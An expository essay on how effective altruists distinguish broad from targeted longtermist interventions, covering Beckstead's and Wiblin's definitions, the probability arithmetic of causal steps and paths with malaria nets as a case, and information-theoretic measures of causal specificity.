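# Broad and targeted longtermist interventions: two kinds, one scale or several dimensions

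## What broad and targeted interventions are

People who want to improve the long-term future usually divide their options into broad and targeted interventions. Broad interventions, such as better schooling, rely on distant benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Targeted interventions, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, aim at a specific effect. The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the distinction in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). It is now commonly used in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.

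### Longtermism, existential risk and ripple effects

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, bases the view on three claims: future people matter morally; most people who will ever exist will live in the future, unless humanity dies out early; and people alive today can predictably influence whether those future people exist and how well their lives go. Beckstead defends a demanding version, arguing that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is astronomically great. He concludes that if present actions can shift that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, those shifts matter most, and he counts an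 improvement of one part in a million as large enough. He does not claim great confidence in this conclusion. The distinction between broad and targeted work concerns the third claim, specifically how people alive today could influence the far future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and some future technologies. Beckstead reports that some people who have studied these dangers put the chance of a civilisation-destroying catastrophe in the next century above 10 per cent, though he warns that such estimates involve subjectivity and selection bias. Even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal if the expected value of the future is astronomical. Suppose that value is V if no catastrophe occurs and roughly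 zero if one does. With a probability p of catastrophe, the future is worth (1 − p)V, so lowering p by one percentage point adds a hundredth of V. Bostrom concludes that people acting from impersonal concern for humankind should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Ripple effects are the indirect consequences of an action that spread from person to person and over time. In Beckstead's example, a doctor cures a child's blindness. Most of us would count the child's better life as the benefit, and perhaps the parents' free time and the school's savings. The child also grows up to affect other people, who affect others, and if this continues for long enough, the total effect may far exceed the benefit to the child. Economists make a similar assumption when they treat an economic gain as compounding, much as national economies have grown over the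 past two centuries.

Some ripple effects only bring forward what would have happened anyway. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have. Beckstead uses the term "trajectory changes" for ripple effects that permanently alter the course of events. For example, the framers of the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote has been hard to alter since. Averting an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, but there are many smaller ones. Beckstead says one can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each. Few of the smaller changes are predictable, so he doubts that specific guesses about them would help much and suggests highly indirect methods instead, such as better education, science and political systems.

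Broad interventions can reduce existential risk, and targeted ones can serve other goals. Beckstead notes that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, a broad intervention, would reduce existential risk. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the goal of avoiding catastrophe from the goal of improving futures in which humanity survives. A person could pursue either goal by broad or targeted means.

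### The definition of 2013

Beckstead explains the distinction mainly by example. Improving education for talented youth is a very broad way of shaping the far future, and preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is a very targeted one. In general, broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted approaches aim at more specific effects on the far future or at a relatively narrow class of positive ripple effects.

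That sentence contains two tests. The first is whether anyone can foresee the benefit, which depends on what people know. The second is how narrow the aim is, which depends on what they are trying to do. The tests give the same result in each of the two main examples. Nobody can tell how a mathematics teacher will benefit the great-grandchildren of a gifted fourteen-year-old student, and an engineer working on asteroid deflection is aiming at a single effect. But the tests can give different results, since a person can aim at a narrow class of effects without knowing which of them will occur.

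The results of both tests also depend on the plan behind an activity, not just the activity itself. A donor who pays for scholarships because educated people tend to do useful things is a clear case of the broad approach. A second donor who pays for the same scholarships for the same students, but does so because he wants more astronomers to track asteroids, is somewhat closer to the targeted end.

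Beckstead places a third example, "Teach our children to be good stewards of the future", somewhere between the other two. He does not explain why. A natural reading is that such teaching is narrower than general schooling, because it aims at the ripple effects of people's concern for later generations, but does not target a particular danger.

Beckstead drew the distinction to find out how much his argument about the far future should change what people do. Most people judge good works by their short-run, fairly predictable benefits. Someone who accepts the argument but still judges this way is in effect assuming that the ripple effects of everyday good works exceed the results of the best targeted attempts. If that assumption is right, ordinary standards may need only modest correction, and the useful research would be into which causes have unusually large ripple effects. If it is wrong,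 the argument implies a bigger change in practice, and the pressing questions become which existential risks are largest and how much it would cost to prepare for them. In 2013, Beckstead thought nobody knew whether the assumption was right.

He asked where on a spectrum the best opportunities lie. The strict dichotomy is largely a later habit of speech. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, for instance, presents his distinction as one between "two different ways" of influencing the long-term future ("narrow" being a synonym for "targeted") and leaves the spectrum out of its opening definition. *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, a 2020 podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes further and lists "broad urgent" and "targeted urgent" longtermism as separate schools of thought. The EA Forum entry on longtermism keeps the scale. It compares "broad"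 and "targeted" to "tall" and "short", words that divide a continuous quantity into two regions, and recommends asking how broad an intervention should be.

Beckstead may have encouraged this habit. On 13 July 2013, two months after the date on his thesis, he gave a talk called *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* at a weekend gathering of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The title sounds like a contest between two sides, and in the talk he asked whether one approach is better than the other.

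### A graded list of examples

In a Vox newsletter in October 2018, the journalist Dylan Matthews ran highlights from a longer list of examples by Beckstead. A blog post, *Planning For A Distant Future* (2018), reproduces part of the list. The list fits the subject of the July 2013 talk and may well come from it, but this is a guess, because the post describes the source only as "a paper" and gives no title.

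| Position on the scale | Examples |
|---|---|
| Highly targeted | Technical research towards a "Friendly AI"; advocacy of nuclear disarmament to prevent a nuclear war; cuts in carbon emissions to make climate change a smaller problem |
| Moderately targeted | Telling people about the importance of shaping the far future; telling people about the importance of helping animals; research on the risks and opportunities of future technologies |
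| Very broad | Faster computers, so that people everywhere work more efficiently; changes to intellectual property law to speed up innovation; advocacy of open borders, so that people can move to better-governed countries; work for Wikipedia to improve how the site functions |

The blogger mentions still broader items but leaves them out as too vague.

The very broad projects have quite definite near-term aims. A campaigner for patent reform knows which law she wants to change and what she expects to follow, at least for the next few years, but she leaves open the effect on the far future. At the other end of the table, reducing carbon emissions counts as highly targeted although it involves farming, industry and politics all over the world, presumably because it addresses a specific danger. So the table seems to rank projects by how precisely they specify the distant problem, and hardly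 at all by how simple or confined the work is. Other writers use "broad" for the number of causal routes from an intervention to its effect, and in that sense reducing carbon emissions might well count as broad.

### The restatement of 2017

In October 2017 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours published an interview with Beckstead, who was by then making grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The summary of highlights in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin 2017) credits him with a distinction between targeted changes, "very important in a narrow range of scenarios", and general changes, "useful in a broad range of cases". A scenario is one of several mutually exclusive ways in which the future may unfold. The wording comes from the summary rather than Beckstead's own remarks, so its exact phrasing should be treated with caution. But he had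 already drawn a similar contrast in the abstract of his 2013 talk, between work on "specific pivotal challenges and opportunities" and work on humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them.

The criterion in the thesis is whether anybody can foresee the far-future effect and how narrowly the planner aims at it. The restatement instead uses the number of possible futures in which the change would be useful. A project can score high on one criterion and low on the other.

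Beckstead investigated disaster shelters in 2014, according to the list of his writings in *blogposts and other*. Shelters are meant to have one specific effect, which is that enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it, so they are targeted by the 2013 definition. But they might be useful after a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact. That is a wider range of futures than asteroid deflection covers, so they are closer to the broad end under the restatement.

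In the interview, Beckstead recommends getting more able people into United States government jobs relevant to artificial intelligence. This project is fairly broad by the 2013 definition, because nobody can list in advance what those people will do. By the restatement, it is fairly targeted if most of its value comes from futures in which AI becomes very powerful during their careers. Beckstead adds that the jobs might be useful for other causes too, so the example is not a pure one. On these assumptions, the two projects rank in opposite orders under the two criteria.

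The summary also distinguishes the two kinds by the size of the benefit, describing targeted changes as "very important" in few scenarios and general changes as merely "useful" in many. In practice, changes that help in more scenarios may often help less in each, but this isn't guaranteed. A change could be slightly useful in one scenario, or enormously valuable in nearly all of them, and it isn't obvious whether to call either one targeted or general.

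Readers have tended to treat the two definitions as one. The EA Forum entry on longtermism credits the distinction to the thesis but defines targeted longtermism as a focus on "specific, identifiable scenarios", which is much closer to the 2017 wording. This confusion makes it hard to interpret a change in Beckstead's views. According to Wiblin's summary, Beckstead had over time become less sceptical about targeted changes, which could mean either that he now thought people were better able to foresee distant effects or that he now thought a few scenarios were important enough to deserve special preparation.

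### Three possible answers

"Broad" and "targeted" may name two kinds of intervention, two ends of one scale, or several independent properties that people combine under each word. The answer matters in practice, for example to a funder who can afford only one of three projects: the shelters, a programme to place people in government jobs relevant to AI, or a school for gifted children.

If broad and targeted interventions are two distinct kinds, the funder should first sort her projects by kind. What she has learnt about each kind would then apply to every project in it. Evidence that broad work has done well in past centuries would favour every broad project she is considering, and she could reasonably divide her budget between the two kinds before looking closely at any project.

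If there is one scale, any line between broad and targeted would be arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask which side a project falls on. She would ask how broad her spending should be and look for projects near that point. That works only if she can rank any two projects by breadth and every reasonable test of breadth gives the same ranking. The shelters and the government jobs are already hard to rank this way.

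If "broad" and "targeted" cover several properties, a project needs a separate rating on each, and these ratings together form its profile. There are four candidates: pathway specificity (how many causal paths lead from the work to its intended effect, and how closely the work is tied to that effect), scenario dependence (how much of the expected value comes from a few scenarios), timing, and leverage (the expected change in long-run value for each extra unit of money or work). An argument for broad or targeted work would then apply only to the property it concerns. For example, the objection that nobody can predict the distant future counts against a plan that needs a particular effect to occur centuries from now. It counts much less against a plan that is narrow only because it depends on a single scenario, if that scenario would arrive within a decade and with some warning.

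The properties might still tend to occur together. If nearly every project with a precise aim also depended on few scenarios and produced its benefits soon, the funder would lose little by continuing to call such projects "targeted" instead of making four separate estimates.

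## Causal steps and causal paths

In *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?* (December 2015), Wiblin asked whether effective altruists were confusing themselves with these words. By his account, the interventions people typically called broader included studying mathematics, promoting effective altruism, improving humanity's forecasting with prediction markets, and supporting GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor households) or the Against Malaria Foundation (which buys mosquito nets). Those they called narrower included specialising in one technical question about artificial intelligence or nanotechnology, trying to stop Chris Christie becoming US president in 2020, and trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan. Wiblin thought that several distinctions lay behind such lists and that people would argue more productively if they drew each one separately.

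### Six meanings of "broad" and "narrow"

He listed six contrasts, most of them in a single line. Examples are easy to supply.

1. The path to impact may be long or short. Giving a family a mosquito net is a short path to less malaria. Paying for a biology degree, in the hope that the student will one day help to develop a vaccine, is a long one.
2. There may be many possible paths or few. Cash can help a household through food, medicine, school fees or a new roof. A system for deflecting asteroids protects people only by moving asteroids.
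3. The path may work in many possible futures or in only one. Good public record-keeping is useful under almost any future government, whereas a campaign against Christie in 2020 would have mattered only if he had stood.
4. The path may have many weak steps or few, a weak step being a necessary one that might well not happen. An arms treaty may need rival powers to sign it, a hostile legislature to ratify it and inspectors to catch cheats. Routine vaccination with a proven vaccine has fewer such steps.
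5. The weak step may come early or late. A researcher who must first win a scarce fellowship faces it at the start. The developer of a new drug may face it in the last and largest clinical trial.
6. The plan may begin with few routes and open out, or begin with many and narrow down. In Wiblin's example, people who lobby for a better education policy must first get the law changed, and after that there may be many paths to impact. A campaign for a treaty can run the other way, with journalists, scientists and diplomats all helping in their own fashion until everything depends on one vote.

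A causal path can be long and still likely to succeed. Ten steps that each have a 0.99 probability of success have a 0.90 probability of all succeeding, while two steps at 0.5 each have only a 0.25 probability. Wiblin believes the long-term future is overwhelmingly important and expects most causal chains that affect it to be very long by normal standards, but he hopes they might at least have many paths or few weak steps.

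The position of the weak step doesn't affect the chance of success, because the probabilities multiply to the same figure in any order, but it can greatly affect the cost. For example, a plan might have two stages costing $1 million each, one certain to work and the other with a one-in-ten chance. The funder spends $1.1 million on average if the doubtful stage comes first and she stops when it fails, but always spends $2 million if it comes last.

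Wiblin never says which end of each contrast is narrow. He writes that a narrow approach "on any of these definitions clearly has downsides", and he groups "broad, robust or short chains" together, which suggests that he considers long chains narrow. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions instead gives one sense of the term in which broad interventions have many steps as well as many paths. So two people who both count steps could still disagree about which of two projects is the broad one.

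### Direct and indirect, broad and narrow

Owen Cotton-Barratt's reply to the post, *Comment on ‘What is a “broad intervention”’* (2015), offered a simpler vocabulary. He tended to call a short path to impact "direct" and a long one "indirect", and to use "broad" for many paths and "narrow" (or "targeted") for few. He was unsure how consistently other people understood these terms. The EA Forum entry later recorded that some effective altruists use them this way.

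Wiblin recommended drawing a diagram, which makes the two counts easier to see. The diagram shows the intervention, the goal and the events in between, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A causal path is any route from the intervention to the goal that follows the arrows, and each arrow along it is a causal step. The number of steps in a path and the number of paths can vary independently, which gives four combinations of few or many steps with few or many paths.

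| | Few paths ("narrow") | Many paths ("broad") |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps ("direct") | Giving out mosquito nets, to protect the people who sleep under them | Giving cash to poor households, to improve their lives over the next year |
| Many steps ("indirect") | Answering one technical question about nanotechnology, so that a regulator will one day adopt a particular safety rule | Promoting peace, to reduce existential risk |

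The nets and the promotion of peace are the EA Forum entry's examples, and they are at opposite ends of both dimensions, steps and paths. Anyone who learns the distinction from those two alone could easily mistake steps and paths for a single scale.

Cotton-Barratt was "particularly suspicious" of the bottom-left corner. The nanotechnology plan has a single causal path with many steps: the researcher must answer the question correctly, others must notice, the technology must develop as she expected, and the regulator must act on the answer. A mistake in the reasoning about any step could make the whole plan fail. He thought that supporters of interventions in the top-left corner should normally have to meet a higher standard of proof, because it is typically easier to learn how well a direct, narrow intervention works. A trial can test within a couple of years whether nets prevent malaria,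 but no comparable trial could test whether promoting peace reduces existential risk, so he would count the lack of a trial less heavily against promoting peace.

Almost no interventions with far-future goals fall in the top-right corner. Cash can affect welfare next year by many short routes, but it could hardly affect the welfare of people in the year 3000 by a short one. If Wiblin is right about the length of the causal chains that matter, longtermists will mostly choose between the two lower corners.

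### Malaria nets

The typical lists of 2015 put the Against Malaria Foundation on the broader side, while the EA Forum entry uses the foundation's work, distributing bed nets, to illustrate a narrow intervention. Both classifications are reasonable because they are based on different goals. The lists give the foundation's goal as "general human empowerment". The entry gives the goal as saving lives, and describes nets as doing so "in just one way", by protecting people from mosquito bites, and in just three steps: distribution, installation and protection.

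In practice, funders pay for nets with more than one goal in mind. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) that nets avert a death for roughly $3,000 to $8,000. In its model for Uganda, 59 per cent of the benefit comes from fewer deaths among children under five, 9 per cent from fewer deaths among older people, and 32 per cent from higher incomes later in life, on the theory that malaria in early childhood damages development. GiveWell bases the income effect on two studies of past eradication campaigns. It cuts their combined estimate by 70 per cent because it doubts the quality of the evidence, and still worries about how large a share of the benefit the effect makes up. A later grant for about 35 million nets, described in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2024), was also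 meant both to avert some 27,000 deaths and to raise the later incomes of the children protected.

If the goal is to avert deaths this decade, bed nets work through few causal paths, each with few steps. If the goal is higher incomes in twenty years, the chain is longer and runs through childhood development, perhaps schooling, and work. If the goal is human empowerment, there are many more paths, because they include everything that healthier and richer people might go on to do. An intervention's breadth, in the sense of many paths, therefore depends on the goal, and we can't say whether nets are broad without specifying one.

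This also undermines the comparison in the EA Forum entry, which pairs peace with reducing existential risk and nets with saving lives. The two examples differ in both intervention and goal, so a reader can't tell which accounts for the contrast. If the goal in both cases is reducing existential risk, nets can contribute only through the later lives of the people they protect, which involves many causal steps and many paths, as it does for peace. Nets might be far less effective at reducing the risk, but that wouldn't make them less broad.

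Even with the goal fixed at saving lives, "just one way" is debatable. A treated net blocks mosquitoes, and its insecticide also kills mosquitoes that would otherwise have bitten somebody else. *The fabric of life* (2020), a review of research on nets, lists several ways they protect people who don't use them, including mass killing of mosquitoes and fewer chances for mosquitoes to bite infected people. A modelling study, *Quantifying the direct and indirect protection provided by insecticide treated bed nets* (2023), estimated that with 80 per cent of a population under nets, the killing of mosquitoes alone cut non-users' exposure to infectious bites by a further 58 per cent. In the Tanzanian trial data behind *Community benefits of mass distribution* (2025), people without nets were better protected where their neighbours had nets with the added insecticide chlorfenapyr than where they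 had standard ones, although net users were always the best protected.

Someone could defend the entry by saying that all these mechanisms prevent infectious bites and so amount to one path, but one could also count at least two, since one mechanism protects the sleeper and another protects the neighbour. The choice matters in practice because a torn net may fail as a barrier while its insecticide still kills mosquitoes, and an intact net still keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper if they become resistant to the insecticide.

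### The arithmetic of steps and paths

Suppose that each step in a plan succeeds with probability 0.8, given that the steps before it have succeeded. Suppose also that a path succeeds only if all its steps do, and that the plan succeeds if at least one path does.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One path of 2 steps | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| One path of 6 steps | 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 |
| Five independent paths of 6 steps | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁶)⁵ ≈ 0.78 |
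| Five paths of 6 steps that share their first step | 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)⁵] ≈ 0.69 |

Four extra steps reduce the chance of success from 0.64 to 0.26, but extra paths can more than make up for that. A single six-step path fails with probability 0.74. If the five paths are independent, all five fail with probability 0.74⁵, or about 0.22, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.78, which is higher than the short plan's 0.64. Knowing that a plan is indirect therefore gives little indication of whether it will work.

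If the five paths share their first step, none can be completed unless that step succeeds. The remaining five steps of each path give a 0.86 chance that at least one path is completed, and multiplying by the first step's 0.8 chance of success gives 0.69. Adding more paths could not raise this above 0.8. If the paths share their first three steps, the chance falls to 0.50, and if they share five of the six, it falls to 0.33, only a little better than for a single path.

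Paths can fail together even when they share no visible step. A dozen projects for promoting peace may all fail if they rely on the same mistaken theory of why states go to war, even though they may look like a dozen separate paths to lower existential risk. The EA Forum entry's claim that peace can reduce existential risk in "countless different ways" is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, unless we also know how independent those ways are.

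Engineers face this problem when they install back-up systems. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), operating experience at commercial nuclear plants has led to the general conclusion that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable, because one cause can disable both the original equipment and its duplicates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add nothing. The probabilities combine in the same way for paths towards a goal as for safeguards against an accident.

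These figures give the chance that a plan has some effect, not the value of that effect. Wiblin observed that a narrow plan can make up for its drawbacks with greater "force", meaning a very large impact if it succeeds. For example, a single six-step path to an outcome worth 100 units has an expected value of 26, while five independent paths to an outcome worth 20 units are together three times as likely to succeed but have an expected value of only about 16.

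The value also depends on whether successes add up. Suppose the five paths lead to five separate benefits of equal worth, such as five new clinics. The expected number of clinics is 5 × 0.26, or 1.3, whether or not the paths share their first step. Sharing raises the chance of getting no clinics from 0.22 to 0.31, but this is exactly offset by a higher chance of getting several. If all five paths lead to one outcome, such as preventing a particular war, a second success adds nothing. The expected value then falls with the probability of at least one success, from 0.78 to 0.69 of the value of preventing the war. Reducing existential risk is often closer to the second case, since humanity needs to survive a given catastrophe only once. A funder who cares only about the expected total and is paying for separate benefits has much less reason to worry about shared steps.

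### Bottlenecks and harmful links

Wiblin thought most plans in practice have both narrow and broad sections. Suppose the education campaign has a 0.3 chance of changing the law, and the new law then opens five independent paths of five steps, each step with a 0.8 chance as before. The campaign succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.86, or 0.26. This is the same as for the single six-step path, even though most of the diagram looks broad.

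Calling this campaign broad or narrow would be misleading without saying which stretch one means. One can still calculate where extra effort would help. In the earlier plan, whose shared first step has a 0.8 chance of success, adding a sixth path would raise the overall probability from 0.69 to 0.73, while improving the shared step from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.78. People who value a plan for its many paths may be inclined to add more of them even when improving the bottleneck would help more.

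Harm is a harder problem, because the arithmetic so far has treated failure as the worst outcome. Wiblin imagined a plan with many paths to better forecasting, where better forecasting turns out to be harmful. Having more paths then makes harm more likely. The chance of the harmful result is 0.78 with five independent paths, compared with 0.26 with one. He complained that people who describe their work as broad, robust or short-chained usually ignore the uncertainty about whether the final result is good, neutral or bad, and he thought this dangerous.

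In his view, a single step with zero or negative expected value makes the whole chain after it undesirable. This is right if the expected value includes everything that follows from the step, since surgery, for example, does damage before it does good. But it applies only to paths that run through that step. A worthless path wastes effort without affecting the other paths, whereas a harmful one can outweigh their benefits. If four of the five paths would each produce a benefit of 1 and the fifth a harm of 10, and each has the usual 0.26 chance, the plan's expected value is 0.26 × (4 − 10), or about −1.6. The number of paths measures how reliably a plan has effects, so someone still has to judge separately whether those effects are good.

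### Counting steps

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what should count as one step. The EA Forum entry lists three steps for malaria nets, but more than one thing can go wrong within each. GiveWell estimates that between 2 and 10 per cent of the nets bought never reach a household, depending on the country, and that people use about 63 per cent of those that do. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80 per cent of infants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sleep under a net just after a campaign. About half do two years later, and the predicted share after three years is about 20 per cent. "Installation" and "protection" could easily be divided into five or six steps: the family hangs the net, the child sleeps under it, the fabric stays whole, the insecticide stays potent, and so on.

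These percentages are shares of nets or of children, while those in the table are probabilities, and a causal diagram can show the same number for either. If people use 63 per cent of millions of nets, the programme predictably loses about a third of its effect, but if a law has a 63 per cent chance of passing, there is a 37 per cent chance that the campaign achieves nothing.

As a rule of thumb, Wiblin proposed counting something as a step only if it is less than 99 per cent likely to happen. He conceded that the count still depends on what one lumps together. Three links that are each 99.5 per cent likely do not count as steps, but combined into one link they are 98.5 per cent likely and do count. A chain of a hundred such links, taken separately, has no steps under this rule, though it works only 61 per cent of the time.

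Better rules are unlikely to remove the problem. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that in standard causal diagrams "directness is relative to a variable set". The same event can correctly appear as a direct cause of another in a diagram that leaves out everything between them, and as an indirect cause in a diagram that includes some of the intermediate events. So whether an intervention is "direct" in Cotton-Barratt's sense depends on how much detail the diagram includes, just as whether it is "broad" depends on the goal.

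The probability that a path works from beginning to end doesn't depend on how finely its steps are divided. If a step with a 0.8 chance is split into two, the chances of the two new steps must multiply to 0.8, for instance about 0.89 each. The mistake is to give each half the 0.8 that felt right for the whole. Doing this to every step of a plan with three 0.8 steps lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.26, although the plan hasn't changed. People are often reluctant to write down probabilities close to 1, so almost any plan can look hopeless if someone lists enough steps.

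Some comparisons of length also hold at any level of detail. Training nurses who will later hand out nets involves every step of handing out nets, plus the training, so it is more indirect than handing them out directly. Nurse training and a campaign for a treaty cannot be compared this way, because neither includes all the steps of the other, and counting seven steps in one and nine in the other would mean very little.

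Adding more events to a correct diagram also leaves its bottlenecks in place. If every path runs through the passage of a law, the added detail will never reveal a way round the law, because that would already have needed its own arrow. This suggests measuring breadth by how far the chance of success falls if one link fails, which doesn't require counting steps. For a single path, the chance falls to zero. With five independent paths, the failure of any one link leaves four paths, and the chance falls only from 0.78 to 0.70. If the paths share a first step, the chance falls to zero when that step fails. The measure still requires some judgement, since anyone who lumps all five paths together as "society improves" will find one link on which everything depends. But they can check whether it is really one link by drawing it in more detail, whereas a disagreement over whether a plan has six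 steps or nine can go on indefinitely.

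## Causal specificity in the philosophy of causation

A dimmer can set a lamp to many levels of light, whereas a switch can only turn it on or off, even though both act through one wire and look the same in a diagram of causal paths. Philosophers of biology call this a difference in causal specificity. They took up the idea to find out whether biologists are right to treat DNA as more important than the many other molecules a cell needs to make proteins. It is also relevant to targeted interventions, which people often call more "specific" than broad ones without saying what they mean.

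### What makes something a cause

In *Causation in Biology*, the philosopher James Woodward (2009) aims to describe how causes differ from one another. He uses an interventionist account of causation, on which C is a cause of E if changing C would change E in at least some background conditions. C and E are variables, meaning things that can take different values, such as the position of a switch and the brightness of a lamp. The change to C must be an ideal intervention, which alters C and nothing else at that moment. If scholarship holders earn more than other people, this may only be because able children win scholarships. Awarding scholarships by lottery comes closer to an ideal intervention, because a lottery changes who holds one without changing anyone's ability.

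Many things pass this test. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, gives the example of a match, which needs both a strike and oxygen to light. Both cause the flame, though most people feel that the strike matters more. To capture such differences, Woodward described three properties that causal relationships can have to varying degrees: stability (whether the relationship survives changes in background conditions), proportionality and specificity.

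### Two senses of specificity, and proportionality

The dimmer has fine-grained influence, which the switch lacks. Woodward took the idea from David Lewis, who had used "influence" to define causation itself. A cause has a lot of this influence if it can take many states, each state reliably leads to one state of the effect, few of them lead to the same one, and together they can produce most states of the effect. A radio dial has a lot of it because each position brings in a different station. The radio's on/off switch controls whether there is any sound, but not which station plays.

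One-to-one specificity is the degree to which one cause goes with one effect. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, compares an enzyme that binds to a single substance with one that binds to several and so drives more reactions. The first enzyme is more specific in this sense, even if we can do little to fine-tune what it does.

The match can hold between variables or between their values. It holds between variables when the cause affects only one variable and nothing else affects that variable. It holds between values when each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, and the reverse. Suppose a master switch turns ten lamps on and off together. It affects ten variables, so it is not one-to-one between variables. But as Bourrat points out, we can combine several variables into one. The ten lamps then form a single variable whose values are the 1,024 possible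 combinations of on and off. With this wiring only two of those combinations ever occur, one for each position of the switch, so the switch is perfectly one-to-one between values.

Proportionality concerns how much detail a description of a cause includes. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, retell Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at red objects and pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the object was scarlet includes irrelevant detail, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. Saying that it pecked because the object was red is proportional, because this includes everything about the colour that made a difference and nothing more. A lamp's on/off switch can be a proportional cause of whether the lamp is lit, since neither position is redundant, but it gives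 very coarse control. A dimmer whose upper half makes no visible difference gives finer control but has redundant settings.

### Measuring fine-grained influence

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed to measure specificity by how much a person learns about the effect from knowing how somebody has set the cause. Their formula is

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

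Here E is the effect and C the cause. The hat on Ĉ means that somebody has set C by an intervention rather than merely observed it. Without the hat, the result could be high for two things that share a cause but do not affect each other, which is why Simoes (2024) warns against interpreting ordinary information measures causally.

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all possible values, of each value's probability p times log₂(1/p). Entropy is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two fair coins have 2 bits. H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect before anyone knows the setting of the cause, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once the setting is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, I.

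If a dial has four equally likely settings, and each always produces a different one of an effect's four possible outcomes, H(E) is 2 bits. Knowing the setting removes all the uncertainty, so H(E | Ĉ) is zero and the dial carries 2 bits of information about the effect.

If we replace the dial with a faulty switch, outcome 1 always occurs when the switch is off, and all four outcomes are equally likely when it is on. If the switch is on half the time, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 and the other three have 0.125 each, so H(E) is about 1.55 bits. Knowing the setting leaves no uncertainty when the switch is off and 2 bits when it is on, an average of 1 bit. The switch therefore carries about 0.55 bits of information about the outcome.

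If the switch is on nine times in ten, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.325 and the others have 0.225 each. H(E) rises to about 1.98 bits, but the uncertainty that remains once the switch's position is known rises to 1.8 bits. The switch therefore now carries only 0.18 bits of information about the outcome, even though each position has the same effects as before.

Griffiths and colleagues concluded that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. The choice of distribution can change which of two causes is more specific. If people leave the four-way dial at one setting 97 per cent of the time and use each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the dial carries about 0.24 bits, less than the switch that is on half the time.

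A cause's specificity also depends on the other causes of the same effect. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, illustrates this with a radio that has eight stations. The dial carries 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off. If the radio is on half the time, the dial carries 1.5 bits overall and the on/off switch carries 1 bit. With only four stations, the dial and the switch would each carry 1 bit.

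### Measuring one-to-one specificity

Mutual information can be the same for a one-to-one relationship and a many-to-one relationship. Bourrat imagines two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has two variants, one of which makes the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has four variants, two of which give resistance. If the variants are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But replacing one variant with a different one at random always changes whether the first strain is resistant, and does so only two-thirds of the time in the second.

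To capture this difference, he uses the variation of information:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E)

This measure adds the uncertainty about the effect once the cause is known to the uncertainty about the cause once the effect is known. It is zero when settings and outcomes match one to one, so a higher value means less one-to-one specificity. It is 0 bits for the first strain and 1 bit for the second.

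The four-way dial has a variation of information of zero. For the half-time faulty switch, H(E | Ĉ) is 1 bit, as before. Outcomes 2, 3 and 4 occur only when the switch is on, but outcome 1 leaves an 80 per cent chance that it was off. Uncertainty about the switch given the outcome therefore adds about 0.45 bits, for a total of about 1.45.

| Cause | Mutual information (bits) | Variation of information (bits) | Variation as a share of joint entropy |
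|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way dial, settings equally likely | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable switch (off gives outcome 1, on gives outcome 2), on half the time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty switch, on half the time | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| Faulty switch, on nine times in ten | 0.18 | 2.09 | 0.92 |

The last column is needed because variables with more entropy tend to have a higher variation of information, whatever their relationship. When neither figure is zero, Bourrat therefore divides each by the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about cause and effect together. The dial and the reliable switch are equally one-to-one, although the dial gives finer control.

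A cause can also have a lot of influence without being one-to-one. Calcott describes a radio dial with 100 settings, each of which tunes at random to one of its own two stations. If the settings are equally likely, this dial carries about 6.6 bits, far more than the four-way dial. But its variation of information is 1 bit, because the setting doesn't determine which of its two stations will play.

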